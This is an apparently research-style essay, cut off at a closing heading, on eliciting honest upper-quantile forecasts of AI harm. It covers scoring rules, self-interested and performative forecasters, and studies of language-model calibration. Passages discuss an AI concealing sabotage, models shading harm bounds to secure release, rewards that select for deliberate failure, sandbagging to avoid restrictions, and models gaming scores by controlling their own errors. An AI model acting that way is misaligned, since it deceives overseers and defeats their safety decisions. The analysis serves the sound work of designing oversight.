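The worst outcomes may be the hardest to observe. An AI system could conceal sabotage, or a disaster could destroy the company that was due to pay the forecaster's bonus. The score then rewards forecasters for reporting a quantile of only the outcomes that get scored. Suppose that a forecaster's beliefs are standard normal, and that the developer discovers only half of the outcomes above 1.64 and the rest go unscored. The best report for the 99th percentile falls from 2.33 to 2.06, and outcomes exceed that report 2 percent of the time. If no outcomes above 1.64 are scored, the best report is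 1.56, and outcomes exceed it 6 percent of the time.

The opposite happens if people check forecasts only after something goes wrong. If the developer scores only the worst 5 percent of quarters, the best report rises to 3.29. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster reported the true mean in each case, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average absolute error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the other forecaster. Over the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

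*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the incentive to raise alarms. A false alarm has no consequences for the forecaster if nobody evaluates it, and an alarm that comes true makes them look good. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. A developer with limited time to investigate could review every quarter in which the forecast was high, whether or not anything happened.

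Suppose a forecast of 9 incidents persuades the developer to add safeguards, and only 2 incidents follow. The count is accurate, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the extra safeguards, so it can't be used to score a forecast that assumes they are absent. The developer can instead ask for a forecast that assumes the safeguards will be in place, and score that. It can also score forecasts of something it observes, such as the number of attacks the safeguards block, but this elicits a quantile of blocked attacks, and relating that to prevented harm still takes judgement.

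### Asking for the probability of crossing a threshold

The developer can fix a level, such as 20 incidents, and ask for the probability of exceeding it, instead of asking for the level that incidents have a 1 percent chance of exceeding. Gneiting notes that this probability is the mean of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so scores that elicit means also elicit probabilities. The Brier score is one of these, and its excess loss is the squared error in the probability.

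This question lets the developer choose a threshold that matters for a decision, such as the number of incidents its response team can handle. The score needs no assumption about the mean, and nobody has to measure the exact size of a disaster to know that it crossed the threshold. But if nobody detects the event or someone prevents it, the developer has the same difficulty as before.

Asking the forecaster directly for the probability of exceeding a threshold also doesn't make dishonesty easier to detect. A forecaster who reports 1.64 as their 0.99 quantile is stating a 1 percent chance of exceeding 1.64 when they believe it is 5 percent. If the developer asks for that probability, the dishonest answer of 1 percent gets the better Brier score whenever the outcome doesn't exceed 1.64, which is again 95 percent of the time. Telling the two answers apart at two standard errors takes about 475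 forecasts with the Brier score and about 300 with the logarithmic score.

The choice of score matters more for rarer events. If someone believes that a disaster has a one-in-10,000 chance but reports zero, their expected Brier score worsens by only 0.00000001. Their expected logarithmic penalty is infinite, because the penalty is infinite if the disaster happens. But reporting one in 100,000 instead would worsen their expected logarithmic score by only about 0.00014.

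A single probability gives no more information about severity than a single quantile does. The developer can ask for probabilities at several thresholds, such as 20, 200 and 2,000 incidents, and add up the Brier scores. Summing over all thresholds gives the CRPS, and summing only over high ones concentrates the score on the tail. Unlike scoring only the bad quarters, this keeps the honest answer optimal, because the developer chooses the thresholds in advance and scores every quarter.

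## What if the forecaster can influence the outcome or gains from the answer?

Scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score and can't affect the outcome. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, points out that most work on scoring rules assumes the expert has no stake in how the forecast is used. McCarthy (1956) explicitly stated the assumption that the forecaster can't influence the outcome.

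Staff who forecast harm from their own product may break the assumptions that the forecaster doesn't gain from the answer and can't influence the outcome. They may hold shares that rise when the product is released, and their forecast may determine how many safeguards the developer adds. A model that forecasts its own conduct also produces the outcome.

### A forecast that decides a release

Suppose a forecaster believes that next quarter's harm, measured in standard deviations from its usual level, follows a standard normal distribution. The forecaster's honest 0.99 quantile is 2.33. The developer will release a new product only if the forecaster reports 2.0 or less, so an honest answer blocks the release.

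Reporting exactly 2.0 raises the expected pinball loss by about 0.0018, from 0.0267 to 0.0285. If the developer deducts $100,000 per unit of loss, this shading costs the forecaster $184. Anyone who gains more than that from the release does better by reporting 2.0, even if they believe harm has a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding that level. In a staff survey with no payment attached, the forecaster loses no money by shading.

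Reporting a bound below 2.0 would increase the forecaster's expected loss without any further benefit, so dishonest answers cluster at the threshold. A developer who sees many bounds just under the release limit has reason to suspect dishonesty, although a single forecast can't show this pattern.

Banks face a similar temptation, because regulators set their capital requirements from the 0.99 quantiles of trading losses that the banks themselves report. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. With 63 trading days in a quarter, losses should exceed an accurate 0.99 quantile 0.63 times per quarter on average. They exceeded the reported quantiles an average of 0.09 times per quarter in 2002–2006 and 1.52 times in 2007–2009, although the average for the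 whole period was 0.54, close to the expected figure.

Banks that were short of capital, and so had the most to gain from a low bound on losses, had losses above it more often. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the bound 1.17 more times in the next quarter. This comparison controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

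A bank's risk model might also get worse when the bank is in trouble. To separate this from a motive to under-report, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with five or more exceedances in a year faces extra scrutiny and costs, so a bank with four has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, but less reason to avoid more after that. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceedances in the next quarter as banks just below it. The result held when Begley and colleagues controlled for earlier exceedances, which helps address the possibility that the banks above the threshold had worse models to begin with.

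The penalty for exceedances was also weak. The capital requirement was 3 times the reported bound, and the multiplier rose to its maximum of 4 after ten or more exceedances. A bank that halved its bound would still need a third less capital at the highest multiplier, though it would face extra scrutiny. The higher multiplier also came later, when the bank might find it easier to raise capital.

### Paying more or cancelling the gain

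The developer could raise the penalty for inaccuracy. If release is worth $10,000 to the forecaster, the penalty must exceed $5.4 million per unit of loss to make honesty the better choice. An honest forecaster would then lose about $145,000 a quarter on average. A fixed salary could make up for that, but in the 1 percent of quarters when harm exceeds the bound, the average penalty would be $1.8 million. Few employees could pay that, and the threat would give them a strong reason to keep incidents from being recorded.

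Even at that rate, a forecaster whose honest bound was 2.2 would report 2.0. This may not matter much because, as Boutilier notes, the incentive to misreport is strongest near the point where the decision changes, and a decision maker who has set that point well is almost indifferent there. But the pinball loss is so flat in the upper tail that the incentive can extend over a wide range. At $100,000 per unit, a gain of $1,070 is enough to make people lower their reports whenever their honest bound is up to 0.68 above the threshold.

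Boutilier's solution is to subtract the forecaster's gain from their pay. If release is worth $10,000 to the forecaster, the developer deducts $10,000 whenever the release goes ahead, on top of the usual penalty. The deduction cancels the gain, leaving only the penalty. Boutilier proves that, for probability forecasts, every payment that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the forecaster's gain from the decision. The same cancellation works for the pinball loss.

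Forecasters may refuse this arrangement. Someone who expects the release to happen without their forecast would rather stay silent and keep the $10,000. To ensure they participate, the developer may have to pay them as much as they stand to gain.

The developer also has to know the size of the gain. If its estimate is $500 too low, the remaining $500 still outweighs the $184 cost of shading. If its estimate is $500 too high, the forecaster profits from blocking the release. Someone whose honest bound is 1.9 can block it by reporting slightly above 2.0, at a cost of about $12. For an AI model that prefers some decisions to others, the developer may not know how strong that preference is or have anything to deduct it from.

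According to Boutilier, keeping the threshold secret reduces the incentive to understate the bound but doesn't remove it. Secrecy can also lead more forecasters to understate their bounds. Suppose a forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 3, and release is worth $1,000 to them. Any small reduction in the bound they report makes release a little more likely. At $100,000 per unit of loss, the forecaster's best report is 2.13, and they believe harm will exceed that 1.7 percent of the time. Forecasters whose honest bounds are well above 2.0 would also understate them.

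Another approach is to give the forecaster the same interests as the decision maker. The review *Forecasting* (2020) mentions work that links quantile scores to profit-sharing. Profit-sharing works if the decision maker bears the losses. But if most of the harm from an AI product falls on other people, a share of the developer's profits gives the forecaster one more reason to report a low bound.

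### Separating the forecaster from the beneficiary

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the people who report a risk no longer depend on those who benefit from a low figure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably making up numbers.

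The experiment covered 473 plants. For half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many were just below it, as we would expect from the release example. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Because auditors got all the changes at once, Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each contributed, though they have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

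An AI developer could copy much of this. An outside body could choose the forecasters, pay them from a common fund and give them access to internal test results. But outsiders usually know less about a product than the people who built it, so their honest bounds will be less informative. If a model would otherwise forecast its own behaviour, a second model could do it instead, though a copy of the first might share its preferences.

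A forecast is harder to audit than a water test, because an auditor can take another sample from the same pipe but can't measure a forecaster's belief that harm has a 1 percent chance of exceeding 2.33. An audit can check whether the forecaster left out test results, changed assumptions without a reason or gave a different figure in private. It may still miss shading, since reporting 2.0 instead of 2.33 could easily pass as a reasonable judgement about the tail. If an audit examines 20 percent of forecasts and always recognises shading, the fine has to be above $50,000 to deter someone who gains $10,000 from shading. If it recognises shading only one time in ten, the fine has to be above $500,000.

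### Forecasts that change the outcome

A performative forecast is one that affects the outcome it is about. A forecast of many incidents may lead the developer to add safeguards, or may attract attackers by publicizing a weakness. An honest forecast has to allow for its own effect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once they have made it.

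A situation can have several fixed points, which are forecasts that would be right once people have reacted to them. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be right. If the outcome probabilities vary continuously with the forecast, at least one fixed point exists.

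When a forecast affects the outcome, proper scoring rules generally don't reward reporting a fixed point, which is a forecast that equals the probability it produces. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 20 percent if the forecast is 20 percent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance by 0.2 points. The fixed point is 20 percent, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.160. A forecast of 10 percent lowers the chance to 18 percent and the expected penalty to 0.154, the lowest available. A forecaster who wants only a good score will therefore say 10 percent while believing the chance is 18 percent.

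At the fixed point, a small error in the forecast barely raises the expected penalty, because the penalty is at its minimum there. A small move in the event's chance away from 50 percent lowers the penalty by more, because the event becomes easier to predict, so the forecaster can reduce its expected penalty by accepting some inaccuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under every strictly proper score. If the influence is smooth and varies at random, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one.

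They also show that, for a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the gap between the reported and actual probability is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50 percent. In the example, this bound is 0.2 × 40, or 8 percentage points, which equals the gap between 10 and 18. If the strength of the influence is below 1, dividing the bound by 1 minus that strength gives the report's largest possible distance from the fixed point. In the example, this is 10 points, which is also the actual distance.

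For yes-or-no events, a developer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a score that makes the error as small as they like. This score penalizes inaccuracy much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With the influence in the example and a maximum error of one percentage point, the penalty for a small misreport is about 28 times as large near two thirds as near one half. With an influence of 0.5, the ratio is more than 4,000. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has similarly uneven penalties. A model trained on one might learn very little about probabilities in the range where the penalties are small.

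With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to that influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, close to the 0.11 in the example, measured the same way. The simulated influence was random and often strong, so the average doesn't show how large the error would be in practice.

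### Audits of influential forecasts

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a similar model. The chance that an audit catches a misreport rises with the square of the error, and the forecaster pays a fine if caught. In one version, the true probability moves towards the forecast, as in the attack example. In another, extreme forecasts push it towards 50 percent, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems certain to win.

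No finite fine makes a strictly proper score reward exact honesty in these models, except when the true probability is 50 percent or one of the extremes. An audit almost never catches a tiny misreport, so the expected fine is too small to offset the gain from influencing the event. In the attack example, if the chance of getting caught equals the squared error and the fine equals the largest possible Brier penalty, the best report rises from 10 to 16 percent. A fine ten times larger raises it to 19.4 percent.

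Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat salary instead of paying for accuracy, while keeping the audits. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from influencing the event and does best by avoiding the fine. But a flat salary gives the forecaster no reason to learn more about the risk. The auditor also has to know the true probability well enough to recognise errors, in which case the developer could ask the auditor instead. Chan acknowledges this problem and adds that it is unclear how to fine an AI system.

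It is also unclear which probability an honest forecaster should report. Chan wants the probability as it was before the forecaster spoke. If that was 90 percent and extreme forecasts push the event's probability towards 50 percent, announcing 90 percent lowers it to about 64 percent. Chan's payment would then reward the forecaster for announcing 90 percent, even though that number is wrong as soon as the public hears it.

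### What influence does to a quantile

These results are about probabilities, but a short calculation illustrates how the pinball loss behaves under simple forms of influence, though it does not prove a general theorem. A report x is called self-consistent if, once the forecaster has announced x, the outcome has probability τ of being at most x.

Suppose the report x only shifts the outcome by some amount g(x), so that Y = g(x) + Z, where Z has a fixed distribution. The pinball loss depends only on the difference between the outcome and the report, which is Z − (x − g(x)), so the expected loss is lowest when x − g(x) equals the τ-quantile of Z. This is also the condition for x to be self-consistent. If such a report exists, the forecaster can't use this kind of influence to lower its expected loss by reporting dishonestly.

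For example, suppose each unit added to the bound x leads to safeguards that lower harm Y by half a unit, so Y = Z − 0.5x. If Z is standard normal and τ = 0.99, the best report satisfies 1.5x = 2.33, so x = 1.55. Once the forecaster reports this bound, harm has a 1 percent chance of exceeding it. If several reports are self-consistent, their expected losses are equal, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to choose the one with the least harm.

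Now suppose the report changes the spread, so that Y = s(x) × Z, where s(x) is the standard deviation and Z is standard normal. The slope of the expected loss is then

F(x) − τ + s′(x) × φ(x/s(x)),

where F is the distribution of the outcome after the announcement, s′ is the slope of s, and φ is the standard normal density. At a self-consistent report, the first two terms cancel and the last one remains. The forecaster can therefore lower the expected loss by moving the report in whichever direction narrows the distribution.

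In the table, τ is 0.99 and the self-consistent report is always 2.33, where the standard deviation is 1.

| Effect of a report one unit higher on the standard deviation | Best report | Chance that harm exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| Falls by 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.8% |
| Rises by 0.1 | 2.18 | 1.3% |
| Rises by 0.3 | 1.28 | 3.1% |

The last two rows are the dangerous cases, which could arise if a high bound triggers an overhaul with unpredictable effects while a low one leaves a familiar routine in place. When the standard deviation rises by 0.1, the forecaster gains only 0.0002 from the best report, so even a weak preference for honesty would outweigh that gain. When it rises by 0.3, the gain is 0.0056.

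The incentive can also work in the developer's favour. Incident counts can't be negative, and low counts usually vary less. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the lowest expected loss is 0.062 when the mean is 4 and 0.034 when it is 1. Someone who can prevent incidents therefore gets a better score by doing so. But a model with complete control over its own errors could get a perfect score by making exactly nine every quarter and forecasting nine, just as it could by making none and forecasting zero.

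Smoothing the loss solves none of these problems. The ELF loss is the pinball loss with random noise added to the outcome, and the forecaster's report doesn't affect that noise. Narrowing the distribution of the outcome still makes the noisy outcome easier to predict. The noise also doesn't affect what someone gains from a release. In the release example, reporting 2.0 instead of the best report adds 0.0018 to the expected loss without smoothing, 0.0020 with h = 0.05, and about 0.004 with h = 0.2. At $100,000 per unit of loss, the penalty with smoothing is $200 or about $400, compared with a gain of $10,000.

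### Conditional forecasts

Sometimes no forecast can be correct once the developer responds to it. If the developer adds strong safeguards whenever the forecast is high and none when it is low, a high forecast may always be too high and a low one too low. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) suggest asking for a separate forecast for each action the developer might take. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, and nothing else affects both the action and the outcome, then the outcome under each action no longer depends on the forecast, so a correct answer exists again.

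Ordinary scoring rules still don't reward honesty, because the developer sees the outcome only under the action it chose. Suppose it will keep an old model or switch to a new one, depending on which has the lower 0.99 bound on harm. Harm from the old model has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and harm from the new one has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The honest bounds are 3.16 for the old model and 2.33 for the new one, so an honest developer would switch.

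The forecaster's expected loss is then 0.0267. By reporting 3.5 for the new model, the forecaster can persuade the developer to keep the old one, whose harm is higher but easier to predict. The expected loss falls to 0.0133. The developer never observes the new model's harm, so it can't penalise the false bound of 3.5. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example with probabilities and the Brier score, and prove that ordinary scores fail in general, even when a correct conditional forecast exists.

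One of their solutions is to pay forecasters according to how good the outcome is for the decision maker. A forecaster then earns less if overstating harm from the new model leads the developer to keep the old one, which does more damage. Many inaccurate forecasts would still lead to the right choice, so the developer also adds a small proper score for the forecast under the chosen action. This score must be too small to outweigh the difference in outcome between the best action and the next best, so the developer must know a minimum for that difference before asking for forecasts.

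They also propose removing the advantage of predictable outcomes by penalizing the forecaster only for the gap between the forecast and the true distribution. The developer doesn't know the true distribution, but Boeken and colleagues give unbiased ways to estimate the gap under two common scores, using at least two outcomes for each action. But an AI developer that makes a major release once may never get a second outcome under the same conditions.

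Another method, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011, is to choose the action partly at random and give more weight to the outcomes of unlikely actions. If the developer had a 5 percent chance of choosing the new model whatever the forecast, it would multiply the forecaster's penalty by 20 when it chose that model. The expected penalty for a false bound would then be the same as if the developer always chose the new model. But this requires occasionally releasing a system that is forecast to be dangerous.

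Conditional forecasts help least when a model forecasts its own behaviour, because the model can still adjust that behaviour to match its forecast even when the developer's decision is fixed.

### Deliberate misreporting and training that selects answers

A forecaster misreports deliberately if they believe one thing and state another to benefit. Training can produce the same answers without that intention, because it reinforces high-scoring answers whether or not the model represents the honest answer.

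*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a reward that gives a model one point for a correct answer and subtracts twice the squared error of its stated confidence. If the model has probability p of answering correctly and reports p, its expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero, so the model can expect a higher reward from that than from trying a question it will probably get wrong.

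After training with this reward, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered 53 percent of the easy questions and 10 percent of the hard ones in one question set. Training for correctness alone gave 63 and 21 percent. The formula predicts this larger relative drop on hard questions. The experiment shows that the reward selected for failure, but not that the model planned to fail.

Giving the model enough credit for correct answers fixes this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the squared error only once, so the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of being right, and it always rises with p. On a similar set of questions, the paper's 7-billion-parameter model got 62 percent right, compared with 63 percent after training for correctness alone. Its average calibration error was 3 points instead of 37. Damani and colleagues note that the logarithmic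 score can't replace the squared error, because its penalty has no upper limit and can exceed any fixed credit for a correct answer.

The same approach works when a model forecasts the 0.99 quantile of its own benchmark score. Suppose the reward is the benchmark score minus the pinball loss. If the model's average score when it tries is m, a forecast of zero has an expected loss of 0.99m, and the best forecast's expected loss is no higher. Trying and making the best forecast therefore gives an expected reward of at least 0.01m, while failing every question and forecasting zero gives a reward of zero. This removes only the incentive to fail that comes from the reward, so a model that expects tighter restrictions if it scores well could still gain by failing.

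Whether training selects for influence depends on how it compares answers. In the attack example, suppose the developer starts with a forecast of 10 percent, observes attacks 18 percent of the time and retrains the model to predict that. Forecasting 18 percent then leads to attacks 19.6 percent of the time, and repeated retraining approaches the honest answer of 20 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, because each update treats the observed outcomes as given. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one retraining reaches. In the bank example, retraining leads to 10 percent if the starting forecast is below 60 percent and to 90 percent if it is above.

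If the developer instead publishes different forecasts on different occasions and reinforces those that score best, training leads the forecaster to answer 10 percent, which has the lowest penalty. Reinforcement learning that scores a group of answers against the same past outcome avoids this, because none of the answers could have affected that outcome.

Developers can also select for low bounds without training anything. Suppose ten versions of a model give 0.99 bounds scattered around the correct value of 2.33, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If their errors are independent and normal, there is a 77 percent chance that at least one version gives a bound of 2.0 or less. A developer who keeps trying versions until one gives a bound low enough to permit release will usually succeed, even if no version systematically understates the bound.

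To check for deliberate shading, the developer can ask for the same bound twice, once when the release depends on it and once when nothing depends on it. A bound that is lower when the release depends on it suggests that the forecaster is responding to the stakes. The test fails if the forecaster can guess its purpose, and a bound that is equally low both times could result from ignorance, training or consistent dishonesty.

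## How well calibrated are language models about quantities and about themselves?

Language models tend to give ranges that are too narrow when estimating unknown quantities, and to overestimate their chances of succeeding at tasks. When researchers ask a model how often it will behave harmfully, its estimate is usually too low. These errors appear even when the answer has no obvious consequences for the model.

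### Intervals for unknown quantities

In most tests, the model gives an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90 percent intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as how large the 2025 silver shortage would be. The models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The intervals contained the true value 79.1 percent of the time for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 61.5 percent of the time for the worst, DeepSeek v3.2.

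*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on rough estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer key lists each answer as a power of ten. The models' 99 percent intervals covered the listed answer only 65 percent of the time on average.

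Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who score very high on conscientiousness. They calculated the answers from raw data on personality, health and jobs, so that models couldn't recall a published figure. The models' 95 percent intervals contained the true figure 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

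The last column of the table shows how much wider the intervals would have to be to reach the stated level, if errors were normally distributed around zero.

| Questions | Stated level | Actual coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News forecasts | 90% | 62–79% | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Rough estimates | 99% | 65% on average | 2.8 times |
| Population statistics | 95% | 9–44% | 3.4 to 17 times |

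The studies used different questions, so these differences don't show which models are best calibrated. The news forecasts may have been easier because the models could look up recent figures. Even on those forecasts, coverage fell as the answers got larger, with most models covering more than 80 percent of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65 percent of answers above 100,000. This is a bad sign for forecasts of damage, because the worst outcomes are the largest numbers.

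Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors. But models current in late 2026 still give intervals that are too narrow. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on simulated datasets with known answers. Some tasks asked for a 95 percent interval for the effect of a treatment. Coverage fell short of 95 percent on both the easier and the harder exam, and intervals were the weakest skill for every model. GPT-6 Astra came first on the easier exam but fourth on the harder one, because its intervals were worse than its point estimates.

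A model's estimate can still be useful when data are scarce. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenEstimate* that estimates from six frontier models were about as informative as five observations of the real quantity. If that also held for incident counts, a developer with forty quarters of data would gain little by asking a model.

### Which end of the interval fails

None of these coverage figures measures how often the true value exceeded the upper end of the interval, which is what matters for an upper quantile. The upper end of a central 90 percent interval is the 0.95 quantile, so 5 percent of true values should exceed it. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's misses were split equally between the two sides, about 10 percent did. But the misses could all have been on one side, so the share could be anywhere from zero to 21 percent.

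A 90 percent interval can leave out 5 percent of the probability at each end, or it can run from the lowest possible value to the 0.9 quantile and leave out 10 percent at the top. Qin and Andriushchenko's prompt asks for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, but it doesn't specify how much probability should lie beyond each bound. Their data would show how often outcomes exceeded the upper bound, but their reported results combine misses above and below the interval.

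Language models' errors can be very lopsided. On questions about Americans' health, Hobor and colleagues found that the models' median estimate was 18.0 percent, while the true median was 40.3 percent. When narrow intervals around such low estimates miss, the true value will mostly be above them. A developer that wants a 0.99 quantile should ask for one explicitly and count how often outcomes exceed it.

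### Why the intervals are too narrow

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Qin and Andriushchenko raised the reasoning effort from low to high, coverage rose from 65 to 73 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 70 to 73 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1's coverage was highest at medium effort, at 78 percent, and fell to 76 percent at high effort. Hobor and colleagues pooled nine reasoning models and found no significant difference in coverage between effort levels. Two models without reasoning were about as overconfident as the others, so reasoning doesn't seem to cause the overconfidence. Model size mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 42.6 percent of the true figures, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 covered only 9.5 percent.

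Models also widen their intervals too little when asked for more certainty, which is a reason to doubt their 0.99 quantiles. In the tests by Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's 90 percent intervals contained the true value 63 percent of the time, its 95 percent intervals 59 percent and its 99 percent intervals 64 percent. Qin and Andriushchenko found that the three models they tested widened their intervals as the stated level rose from 80 to 95 percent, but the shortfall in coverage still grew.

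Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with what they call a perception tunnel. They assume that a model has inferred a distribution for the answer, but that each response uses only a random slice of it as if that slice were the whole. If the slice contains a share β of the probability, a 99 percent interval based on it covers only 0.99β of the full distribution. Coverage can't exceed β, however high the stated confidence level.

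Under the same assumption, if β is 0.65, a model asked for the 0.99 quantile will answer with a value anywhere between the 64th and 99th percentiles of its full distribution. Outcomes will exceed these answers 18 percent of the time on average. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the solution is to ask many times and take the 99th percentile of the answers. Taking the median answer won't fix the problem, because the median settles near the 82nd percentile of the full distribution.

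This works only if the model's full distribution is right. Leban and colleagues' results are consistent with this condition, since about three quarters of the intervals that missed were well centred but too narrow. The health estimates don't fit it because they were centred far too low. If a model's full distribution is too low, most answers to repeated questions will also be too low.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the wording of the questions. In one prompt, Hobor and colleagues ask for a percentage and its "95% confidence interval". Statisticians often use this term for sampling error alone, which is about two percentage points either way in a survey of 2,000 people. A model that used the term in this sense would give a narrow interval even if its estimate of the true percentage were very uncertain. The answers in the science competition are rough estimates, so even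 a good interval for the true quantity would sometimes miss the listed answer.

### Forecasts of their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher probabilities, on average, to the tasks they could solve. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

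In a second experiment, models chose whether to accept programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, and Barkan and colleagues selected tasks so that it could solve half of them. All the models kept predicting a success rate above 50 percent, even after repeated failures. Some, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to decline more contracts and earned more. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, which suggests that the errors in those probabilities were real misjudgements rather than misreporting.

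In the third experiment, the models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave a new probability of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and GPT-4o was the only one of the ten models to become much less overconfident. Reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their success.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found the same bias on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. On one task, both models predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

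The largest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, each of which it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. It then gave a probability for each problem and tried to settle them all. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7 percent, and it settled nine problems, or 10.3 percent.

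| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Someone who knew the overall success rate of 10.3 percent and gave that answer every time would have scored 0.093. Yet the model's ratings were useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 24 percent of the problems it rated at 75 percent or higher and 7 percent of the rest.

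The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. Anyone who picks the problems that look easiest will pick many whose difficulty they have underestimated, even if their judgements are accurate on average. So the study doesn't show how much the model would overestimate its chances on problems someone else chose. There were also only nine successes, some of which used similar proofs.

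Models also struggle to judge how well they will do at a whole type of task. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict one column of a data table from the others, using tables on subjects such as medicine and finance. The models' ratings of their own skill were a comparatively unreliable guide to their accuracy. The spread of a model's predictions was among the better guides, and it can be measured without knowing the right answers.

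### Overconfidence can make an upper bound too high

Overestimating success and giving intervals that are too narrow are both called overconfidence, but they can have opposite effects on an upper quantile. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's stated probabilities for the 87 problems imply about 54 solutions and, if the problems were independent, a 0.99 quantile of about 64. It found nine solutions, so 64 would have held as an upper bound on capability, though it was far too high. When an interval is too narrow, the outcome is more likely to exceed its upper bound.

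A developer who worries that a model could carry out a cyberattack might prefer a bound on its success rate that is too high rather than too low, although this could lead to unnecessary restrictions. But overestimating success is dangerous when the task is to catch attacks. A monitoring model that predicts a miss rate of 1 percent and misses 20 percent of attacks gives its developer a false sense of security.

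Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence may also make one kind of deception easier to notice. A model hiding its abilities might aim for a particular score by deliberately failing some questions. If it overestimates how many of the others it can answer, its score will fall below the target, possibly by enough to look suspicious. A better-calibrated model could hit the target more precisely.

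### Forecasts of their own harm

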